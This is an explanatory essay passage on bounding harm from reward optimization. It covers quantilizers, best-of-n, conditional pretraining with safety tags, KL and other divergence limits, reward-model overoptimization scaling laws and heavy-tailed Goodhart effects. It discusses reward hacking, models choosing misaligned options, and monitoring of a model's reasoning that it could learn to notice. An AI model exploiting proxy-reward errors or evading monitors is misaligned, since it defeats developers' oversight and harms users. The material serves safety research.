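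Imperfect learning is more serious because it can make the model exceed the limit. The network only approximates P(y | good), and the approximation may be poor for prompts unlike those in training. Even on ordinary text, the published models did not match P(y | good). In the privacy task, good sentences contained no detectable personal information, so a perfect model of them would have produced none, but the trained model produced about one item per 770 characters.

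Part of that shortfall may come from generating text without labels. In the toxicity and privacy tasks, the researchers put a single "good" token at the start and blocked the model from generating either label afterwards, so later sentences had no labels of their own. The model had seen some unlabelled text in training, because the researchers left about 1% of segments unlabelled to make ordinary text less unfamiliar. But the derivation above covers only the segment directly after the token. For later segments, the method relies on good sentences tending to lead to more good sentences.

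If a developer labels only some sources, the labels also carry information about the source. For example, if only news articles are labeled, the "good" token indicates both that the text is news and that it is acceptable. Conditioning on it then gives a q-quantilizer over news articles rather than over everything the model has learned. A prompt with no label produces the ordinary mixture of good and bad text.

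### Asking an agent for a reward

Researchers in robotics and game playing have also conditioned models on reward. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* compares its method to Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learned from recorded sequences of rewards, states and actions. A designer specified a high reward and sampled the action that the model predicted would go with it. Such return-conditioned agents need no separate search for the best action, but they can fail in two ways that conditioning on a simple text label mostly avoids.

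One problem with conditioning on reward is that a designer can ask for a higher reward than any in the data. If no recorded game scored above 100 points, the distribution of actions in games with 200 points is undefined, because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A network will still produce an action, but its choice depends on how it extrapolates. It might play like the 100-point players or do something that no player ever did, and the quantilizer's bound covers neither case. A "good" token for text has no higher setting to ask for, but the same problem can still arise on particular prompts, such as a request for a correct proof that nobody has found.

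The other failure is that asking for a high reward can select actions that were lucky rather than good. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 5 or enter a lottery that pays 10 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Players in the training data chose each option half the time. Every player who received 10 had entered the lottery, so an agent asked for a reward of 10 always enters it. It earns 0.1 on average, whereas it would take the sure payment and earn 5 if asked for 5.

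The error arises because the agent conditions on an outcome it only partly controls. In the recorded data, a reward of 10 implies both a choice to play and a winning draw. The agent can reproduce the choice but not the draw. It stays within the density-ratio limit, since it is only twice as likely as the players to choose the lottery, but it no longer gets the high reward that justified the extra risk. Labelling each choice with its average reward instead of the reward it happened to produce would fix this, provided the designer can estimate that average.

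Toxicity scores depend only on the text, so luck doesn't affect them. Luck would affect the labels if a developer labelled investment advice by whether the investment made money. The advice with the best results would include many reckless tips that happened to work, and the model would learn to give reckless tips.

### Labels without a search

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both run the scorer on new outputs and favour those that score highest, so they can exploit scorer errors that no human-written text has triggered. In conditional training, the scorer is run once on a fixed collection of text before the model learns from it, and is not used when the model generates an answer.

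The forum post *The Best Way to Align an LLM* builds on this difference, describing reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater in which the learner will exploit any flaw that is easier to find than good behaviour. Pretraining rewards the model for matching its data, so a few bad examples should lead to a little bad behaviour without making the model search for more. On this view, a model trained on text that is 99% good should behave well about 99% of the time, and developers could get higher reliability by having several models check or outvote each other.

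The post is right about the search, and the 1/q limit holds even when the labels are wrong. But it goes too far in suggesting that this basically solves the problem of getting a model to pursue the intended goals. Voting helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. A 1% failure rate is also far too high if a single failure would be a disaster. The post concedes that behaviour remains uncertain outside the training data, where a capable agent may do the most harm.

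Text in a fixed collection can also deceive the scorer. Spammers and propagandists already write to get past automatic filters. If the scorer labels their work good, the model learns their style as part of what "good" means, though only in proportion to how common that style is.

### *Safety Pretraining* and its harm tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a related approach to larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens of text. They rated web text for harm from 0 to 5 and treated it according to its score. They had another model rewrite harmful passages with explanations and context, and turned the worst material into moral lessons and conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. They also inserted copies of a warning token at random places in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and left safe text untagged.

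At inference, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several partial answers at once. After each new token, it discards the half of the candidates for which the model assigns the highest probability to the warning tag coming next, and keeps the most probable of the rest. This uses the model's knowledge of harmful text to steer it away from producing such text.

They measured safety by the share of harmful requests with which a model complied. After safety-focused instruction tuning, every model had a share near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and large differences reappeared:

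| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The share was about 30% when the researchers added the tags only in instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, and about 8% when they added them in pretraining. This agrees with the smaller 2023 experiments, though again, adding tags in pretraining involved far more tagged text.

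SafeBeam lacks the quantilizer's guarantee because it returns the same answer every time instead of sampling. It also brings back search against a scorer, although the scorer is now the model's own prediction of the tag.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the same methods began. With SafeBeam, models were safest if the tags and rewritten text were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, it was generally better to train on safe text first and introduce them after 20% or 60% of the tokens. The paper suggests that SafeBeam needs accurate estimates of the tag's probability, which improve with longer training on the tags. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text most easily in the internal activations of models that had seen the tags throughout.

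### Should the model see bad text at all?

Unlike filtering, conditional training keeps bad text in the data. This preserves useful knowledge that filtering discards along with the harm. It may also make the model safer, since a model that has never seen a scam may not recognize a request to write one. In the table above, the model trained only on the safest text complied more often than the one trained on everything. Sam and colleagues likewise found that, of the four schedules they tested, training only on safe data produced the least safe base model under ordinary sampling.

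Filtering did help in another experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. An ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data lowered this to 31%. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, equal to about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. These documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it.

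The two filtering results probably differ because the tests measure different behaviors. A model has to recognize harm to refuse a harmful request. When it predicts what an AI would do, it draws on the AIs it has read about, so filtering out stories about treacherous AIs removes some bad examples. In both cases, adding good examples with their context worked better than removing bad ones.

The main argument against keeping bad text in the training data is that the model remains able to produce it. If 10% of the text is bad, the "bad" token makes everything in that category ten times as likely as in ordinary text. A company can block the token in its own product, but anyone with a copy of the weights can still use it. If knowledge is dangerous in itself, such as how to make a weapon, it is safer for the model not to learn it. Tice and colleagues accept that filtering is useful here, and suggest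 that developers might also remove detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help it notice when someone is watching. It would be sensible to filter instructions for rare and serious harms, and to keep, with labels or explanations, examples of the everyday misconduct that a model has to recognize.

### Whether the effect survives later training

Developers almost always train a pretrained model further, so a safer prior is useful only if some of it lasts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reviews research that gives some reason for optimism. According to that research, behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later, and reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to settle on a solution close to the base model in KL divergence.

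Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with added documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding one billion tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them synthetic, worked almost as well as adding documents throughout. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence about what an agent would do.

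In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a one-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They trained one copy on ordinary web pages and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical instruction tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train both to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points for the model trained on web pages and by 6.1 points for the model trained on harmful scenarios and criticism.

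The model refused less often after this training, even though the training included a KL penalty towards the instruction-tuned model. Such a penalty is normally computed only on the training prompts, here arithmetic problems, so it does not directly limit how the model's responses to harmful requests change. A prior that resists such side effects therefore adds protection that the penalty does not provide.

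In tests with preference training, the protection appeared when the safety text came last but largely disappeared when 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The protection also shrank from 9.1 percentage points to about 0.5 when the model had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is closer to the scale of commercial pretraining. The protected model also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier measured at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two models' outputs.

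Lu and colleagues used explanatory text instead of reward tokens, and a reward for correct arithmetic doesn't encourage bad behaviour. A reward that favours harmful outputs is a harder test. In practice, conditional training still leaves a few harmful outputs, and the optimum of KL-penalized training, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, can make them up to 22,000 times as likely.

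## How much each limit lets a rare harmful output grow

Suppose a reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 samples, and the proxy reward ranks that answer above everything else the model could write. Best-of-100 returns the answer whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it with probability 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. Neither method can raise the probability above 1%, because neither makes any output more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

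Developers more often limit an average measure of distance from the pretrained distribution, such as the KL divergence. We can compare such limits by setting each one to best-of-100's value on that measure, then finding the most harmful policy that the limit permits.

### The worst policy at the same distance

Let p be the probability of the harmful answer under the reference, and h its probability after optimization. Merging all the other answers into a single "harmless" outcome leaves two distributions over two outcomes, (p, 1 − p) and (h, 1 − h). By the data-processing inequality, merging outcomes never increases a divergence, so the full divergence is at least the two-outcome one. The two are equal if the policy shrinks the probabilities of all harmless answers by the same factor, so the worst case is the largest h that keeps the two-outcome divergence within the limit. *Fano's inequality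 for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses the same merging step to bound the probability of any event, for the KL divergence and a large family of related measures.

For a maximum ratio of 100, this is immediate:

h ≤ 100 · 0.0001 = 0.01

Total variation, the largest change in any behaviour's probability, is h − p with two outcomes. Its value for best-of-100 is 0.945, so

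h ≤ 0.0001 + 0.945 = 0.9451

The chi-squared divergence is the average, over the reference's outputs, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. With two outcomes it comes to (h − p)² / (p(1 − p)). Best-of-100 has a value of 99²/199, or 49.25, which gives

h ≤ p + √(49.25 · p(1 − p)) = 0.0001 + 0.0702 = 0.0703

For the KL divergence, the limit is ln 100 − 0.99 = 3.6152 nats:

h · ln(h/p) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/(1 − p)) ≤ 3.6152

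This has no neat solution, but it is easy to check one. At h = 0.4675, the left side is 3.9504 − 0.3355 = 3.6149, so the KL limit permits a policy that gives the harmful answer almost 47% of the time. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also derive a shortcut that needs no trial and error:

h ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

It gives 4.308/9.210, or 46.8%. The shortcut is so accurate here because it replaces a term that depends on h with its maximum, ln 2, which occurs at h = 0.5.

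The same calculation for other measures and rarer harms gives the following worst cases:

| Measure | Value for best-of-100 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 94.4 nats | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Total variation | 0.945 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| KL | 3.62 nats | 46.8% | 30.6% | 19.8% |
| Chi-squared | 49.3 | 7.0% | 0.70% | 0.022% |
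| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 4.35 nats | 1.3% | 0.020% | 0.00004% |
| Maximum ratio | 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

The values for best-of-100 come from Mroueh's formulas, which are nearly exact if no harmless answer is common. Every row's limit permits best-of-100, which gives the harmful answer about 1% of the time in the first column of probabilities, but the limits differ in what else they permit.

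### Spending an average on one output

Total variation, KL and chi-squared are all averages, over the reference's outputs, of some function of the density ratio t. The function is ½|t − 1| for total variation, t · ln t for KL and (t − 1)² for chi-squared. Under best-of-100, many top-ranked outputs contribute to this average, with ratios between 37 and 100 for the best 1% of outputs. A different policy can have the same average with most ratios near 1 and a single very large one. In the worst case for KL, the harmful answer has a ratio of about 4,700, while every harmless answer keeps about half its original probability.

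A limit on an average restrains this growth more when the averaged function rises more steeply. Raising an output's probability from a tiny p to a given h adds roughly h²/p to the chi-squared divergence and h · ln(h/p) to the KL divergence. If p is a hundred times smaller, the chi-squared increase is a hundred times larger, but the KL increase grows by only 4.6h nats. The increase in total variation does not depend on p once p is small. The worst policy under the KL limit, which gives the harmful output a probability of 47%, would have a chi-squared divergence of about 2,185, or 44 times the chi-squared limit. A maximum-ratio bound applies to each output separately, so small changes to other outputs cannot make room for a large increase in one.

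Researchers met the same choice in differential privacy, where the aim is to publish statistics from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The standard definition is a maximum-ratio bound: adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, replaces this by a limit ε on the Rényi divergence of order α, which gives

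h ≤ (e^ε · p)^((α − 1)/α)

The exponent is below one, so the permitted multiplier grows as the event becomes rarer. With α = 10 and ε = 0.1, an event of probability 0.5 can become at most 1.17 times as likely, one of probability 0.001 at most 2.2 times, and one of probability 0.000001 at most 4.4 times. Mironov calls this kind of guarantee conceptually weaker and more onerous, because people have to estimate the original risk before they can judge whether the added risk is tolerable. At α = 1 the exponent is zero and the formula gives no limit, which is why KL needs the separate bound above.

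An optimizer can also use much of its KL budget in a short part of an episode. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and allowed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, so the agents could get a steady reward if both sides said nothing. They used much of the budget on the first few silent turns. After that, staying silent added little divergence, because the base model predicted that a silent teacher would stay silent. When the researchers doubled the conversation length but kept the same budget, the agents with 20 nats were silent more often, although their divergence per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

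Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the KL bound also holds when the KL divergence and the event's probabilities are averaged over many cases, such as prompts. If the optimized model's KL divergence from the reference averages 3.6 nats per prompt, and the reference averages one harmful answer in 10,000, the optimized model averages at most 47% harmful answers. The same limit applies to the average grade when an evaluator grades the severity of harm from 0 to 1.

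### What a total-variation limit does to an optimizer

An optimizer would not necessarily choose every policy that a limit permits. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes reward within a total-variation limit makes only reward-optimal actions more likely than the base policy does. These are actions from which the highest possible expected reward is still achievable.

To see why, suppose the best policy within the limit raised the probability of a suboptimal action. Shifting a small amount of probability ε from that action to an optimal one reduces the distance by ε for the first action and adds at most ε for the second, so the policy stays within the limit. But its expected reward is now higher, so the original policy could not have been the best.

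In the earlier example of three plans for raising a share price, the reference chose an ordinary plan (reward 0) 90% of the time, a very good one (reward 0.6) 9.9% of the time and forged accounts (reward 1) 0.1% of the time. A total-variation limit of 0.1 allows forgery to rise from 0.1% to 10.1%, even though no behaviour can change by more than ten percentage points. The optimizer gets the most reward by moving all ten points from the ordinary plan to forgery, which leaves the very good plan at 9.9%.

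The theorem holds even if the base policy perfectly copies people who would never, or almost never, forge accounts. If only actions the designers want to avoid earn near-maximal reward, a total-variation limit is therefore about the worst choice available, because the whole permitted change goes towards those actions.

### When KL does far better

A KL limit leads to 47% harm only if the reward scores the harmful answer above all the others and scores the others equally. The optimizer then uses all of the allowed KL divergence to make the harmful answer more likely. Real proxy rewards usually also score some harmless answers higher than others.

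If the reward is an answer's rank, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the policy with the most reward at a KL divergence of 3.62 nats is a tilted distribution. Its maximum density ratio is about 101, so the harmful answer's probability is about 1%. This agrees with the finding by Gui and colleagues that best-of-n is nearly optimal for rewards of this kind. The KL limit still permits a probability of 47%, but a policy that gave the harmful answer that probability would earn less reward.

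More generally, what matters is how far the harmful answer stands above good harmless ones. Suppose harmless answers with a combined reference probability of 1% all have the same high score, and the harmful answer scores Δ more. In the tilted distribution, the ratio of its probability to theirs is

(0.0001 / 0.01) · exp(Δ/β)

If Δ is zero, the probability of the harmful answer cannot exceed 1%, however small β is. The limit rises to 7% if Δ is 2β, and to 60% if Δ is 5β. A KL penalty therefore works well when the proxy scores a harmful answer as highly as the best harmless ones, but badly when it scores the harmful answer much higher.

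A fixed penalty, unlike a budget, limits the density ratio when the reward has a known range. In the earlier bad case, only the harmful answer earns any reward. If that reward is 1 and β = 0.217, which limits every ratio to about 100, the exact optimum gives the harmful answer 0.99% of the time and moves only 0.036 nats from the reference. With a budget of 3.62 nats, the optimizer gives the harmful answer 47% of the time.

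A developer could instead shrink the KL budget, but this would prevent much useful optimization. To guarantee that at most 1% of outputs are harmful, whatever the reward, the limit must be 0.036 nats in this example, less than a fifth of the divergence of best-of-2. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution, Mroueh's upper limit implies that no method within that budget could raise the average reward by more than 0.27 standard deviations, whereas best-of-100 raises it by 2.5 with the same guarantee against harm.

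Any finite limit on KL divergence rules out outputs that the reference never gives, as do the chi-squared and maximum-ratio limits. Under the total-variation limit above, such an output could still reach a probability of 94.5%.

The guarantee weakens once the harmful answer's reference probability is above zero. For a KL limit of 3.62 nats to keep the optimized model from giving that answer more than 1% of the time, the reference probability would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵⁹ or lower. A specific text of several hundred tokens can be that improbable, but if many different texts would show a harmful behaviour, their total probability is rarely that low.

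### The probability that the multiplier starts from

Even a maximum-ratio bound limits harm only to a multiple of the reference model's risk, and that risk varies between prompts. An average risk of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in 1,000 produces harm 10% of the time and the rest never do. In the second case, best-of-100 would give a harmful answer to the dangerous prompts 99.997% of the time. The average over all prompts would rise only tenfold, to 0.1%, because the risk on each dangerous prompt can't exceed 100%, but anyone who found one of those prompts could get a harmful answer almost every time they used it.

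Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that risk is often concentrated in this way. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

The few largest values often dominate this result, and a small test may contain none of them.

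Small probabilities are also hard to measure. If the probability of a harmful answer is far below 1/k, a test of k samples will almost always find none. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a test cannot tell 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. To be 95% confident that the probability is below p, an evaluator needs about 3/p samples without a failure, which is 30,000 samples for one in 10,000 and three billion for one in a billion. Testing the best-of-100 system makes failures up to a hundred times more frequent, so people have fewer answers to read. But each answer takes a hundred draws, so the model generates no less text.

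Developers can use a small set of test queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output in a much larger set. Jones and colleagues used a separate language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then computed how likely the tested models were to respond with a particular harmful text. This probability can be calculated from the token probabilities, even if the text never appears in a sample. They took the ten largest probabilities from a test set of at most 1,000 queries, fitted a straight line to how these grew on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended the line to predict the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

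This result is useful, but the test queries came from the same distribution as the queries in the simulated deployment, and real users change what they ask. The probability of one fixed text may also be a poor guide to the probability of the behaviour as a whole. Any error in the starting probability carries over to the result. If the true value is ten times the estimate, a multiplier of 100 allows ten times as many harmful outputs as calculated.

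*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, much as nine successive one-in-ten steps make up a one-in-a-billion event. It searches the model's internal activations because searches of input texts often found no example of the event and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that also uses activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Which of the two scored better depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer the older one. The experiments estimated only how likely a particular token was to become the top prediction of a transformer with one, two or four layers, which is much easier than estimating the probability of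 sabotage by a large model.

The number of harmful outputs also grows with use. Jones and colleagues write that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Suppose a reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing some harmful output on each query. Over a billion queries, it produces one such output on average and has a 37% chance of producing none. If optimization makes the output 100 times as likely, the average becomes 100, and at least one is practically certain. In the worst case, the KL limit of 3.62 nats would permit an average of about 200 million.

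A hundred cases in a billion queries would be an excellent record for a harm like rude replies. If a single case would be a disaster, a developer might want the expected number over a billion queries to be no more than 0.01. With a multiplier of 100, the reference probability then has to be no more than 10⁻¹³, and confirming that by sampling would take about 30 trillion answers without a failure.

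## What errors in the reward do to each method

The limits in the previous section hold for any reward, because they depend only on how far a model can move from its reference distribution. Whether moving makes the typical output better depends on how large the errors in the proxy reward are and which outputs they affect.

### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring how quality changes during optimization would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning,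 and scored the results with the gold model.

Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Both formulas are empirical, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which the researchers chose after seeing results up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

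Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimizing against them did less damage. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the optimized model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

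Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with ln n, while that of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of that growth may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. The methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. We therefore can't infer much about a reinforcement learning run from the fact that best-of-n is safe or useful at the same KL divergence.

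In one study, adding an explicit KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The result also covers only average quality, and a large enough penalty can limit density ratios, which early stopping does not do.

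One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above "A sponge". The gold model is therefore also an imperfect proxy for human judgment, and experiments of this kind measure only the gap between two reward models.

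### Why random noise does not explain the fall

Some loss is inevitable even if the proxy's errors are pure noise. Suppose the proxy reward of an output is its true utility V plus an independent error X, and both follow normal distributions. Among outputs whose proxy reward is r above average, the average true utility is above its own average by

r · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If V and X have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility. Utility grows more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls, so noise of this kind cannot produce the downward part of the curves.

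Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and optimization will eventually produce answers far longer than anyone wants. The remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model's outputs change. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula gives an extra gain of b · d · ln k. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. The prediction must also fail for large k, since ln k has no upper limit.

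### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that more comparisons help, but not by what rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The designer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. No method can then raise the average true reward by more than

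σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the limit Mroueh derived for any policy at a given KL divergence. The part with M comes from counting the responses the designer has learned about. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designer has learned nothing about the others, so the best possible policy picks the best of about 2pM responses. The best of m normal draws averages at most σ · √(2 ln m) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, even when the comparisons are noisy.

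Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, raising the KL budget above 7.6 nats doesn't help, and the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, these figures rise to 9.9 nats and 4.5 standard deviations. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, the largest useful n grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formula levels off but does not turn down, because the proxy in the construction gives every response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy harder can waste effort but cannot do harm on average. This isn't guaranteed for a trained network, so the formula is best read as an upper bound on the peak of the curves above. Outcomes can be worse in closely related models. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent that optimizes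 over a large space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained ten copies of each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Logarithmic growth clearly fits best, but the results at this proxy size do not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M fit slightly better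 for the smallest proxy.

The experiment covers only the part of the formula that depends on data, since the researchers always used the best n. They found that n by looking at gold scores, which a developer would not have. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so part of the benefit may come from a wider range of prompts. A version with the tilted distribution gave similar results, but it reweighted the same 8,192 responses and involved no reinforcement learning.

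### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that distribution. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t, so extreme values are rare but not negligible, as with financial losses.

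Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of all outputs that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. Since each of these outputs scores at least t, they contribute at least c to the average, however large t is. The KL cost depends on how rare they were before. With c = 10, and two possible rules for the probability of a score above t, it is as follows:

| Threshold t | New probability | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if it was e⁻ᵗ |
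|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail in the third column, a higher threshold gives the same reward with almost no KL divergence from the pretrained model. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats as the threshold rises, because the outputs above it become rarer as fast as their scores grow.

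In the heavy-tailed case, true utility barely changes if extreme scores come from errors and utility has a light tail. The policy at the higher threshold behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its average utility is about the same, while its average proxy reward is enormous. But this policy makes the high-scoring outputs 10¹³ times as likely as they are under the reference, a larger increase than any quantilizer or best-of-n system of practical size would allow.

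A KL-penalized optimizer will not necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues note that many policies have a very high score, and that which one a model reaches depends on training. But the penalty no longer provides a well-defined target, because the tilted distribution weights outputs by exp(r/β), and the average of that weight under the reference is infinite if r has a heavy tail. A bounded reward avoids this problem but can introduce other errors. If a designer caps the profits and losses in a trading agent's reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both exceed the cap.

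Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average utility of the KL-penalized optimum then grows without limit as β falls, provided utility has no upper limit. The form of the tilted distribution shows why. When the proxy is V + X,

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

so tilting reweights utility and error separately. As long as the tail of the error falls off fast enough, as a normal distribution's does, the average utility at a given β is exactly what it would be with no error at all. The error still uses up KL. If V and X are normal with equal variances, half of the divergence goes to raising X, and a designer with a fixed KL budget gets about 71% of the utility that a perfect reward would give.

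### Conditioning on a high score

A quantilizer samples at random from the outputs above a score threshold, as does a model after perfectly learned conditional training. Kwa and colleagues prove that raising the threshold can return the average utility of these outputs to that of the reference model. This happens if the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error has a light enough tail, average utility instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

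The result concerns the limit of very high thresholds, so it does not rule out a useful quantilizer at moderate q. Suppose utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exactly right for 99.9% of outputs. In the remaining 0.1%, chosen without regard to utility, it adds errors so large and varied that they alone decide the order at the top. The average utility is then:

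| Method | Share of outputs with an error | Average utility | Average utility with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 2.43 | 2.67 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 3.37 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| Best-of-10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | 3.85 |

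Both methods do well until the selected fraction is about as small as the fraction of outputs with errors. Beyond that point, selecting more strongly only yields more errors. The cost bound still holds, because no error becomes more than 1/q times as common as in the reference under quantilization, or n times under best-of-n. The designer loses usefulness in this example, because the misjudged outputs are on average only as good as ordinary samples from the reference. If they were harmful instead, the same selection would make harmful outputs common.

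### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while those of the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which are closer to what a reward model would score in practice, Starling's scores looked roughly normal.

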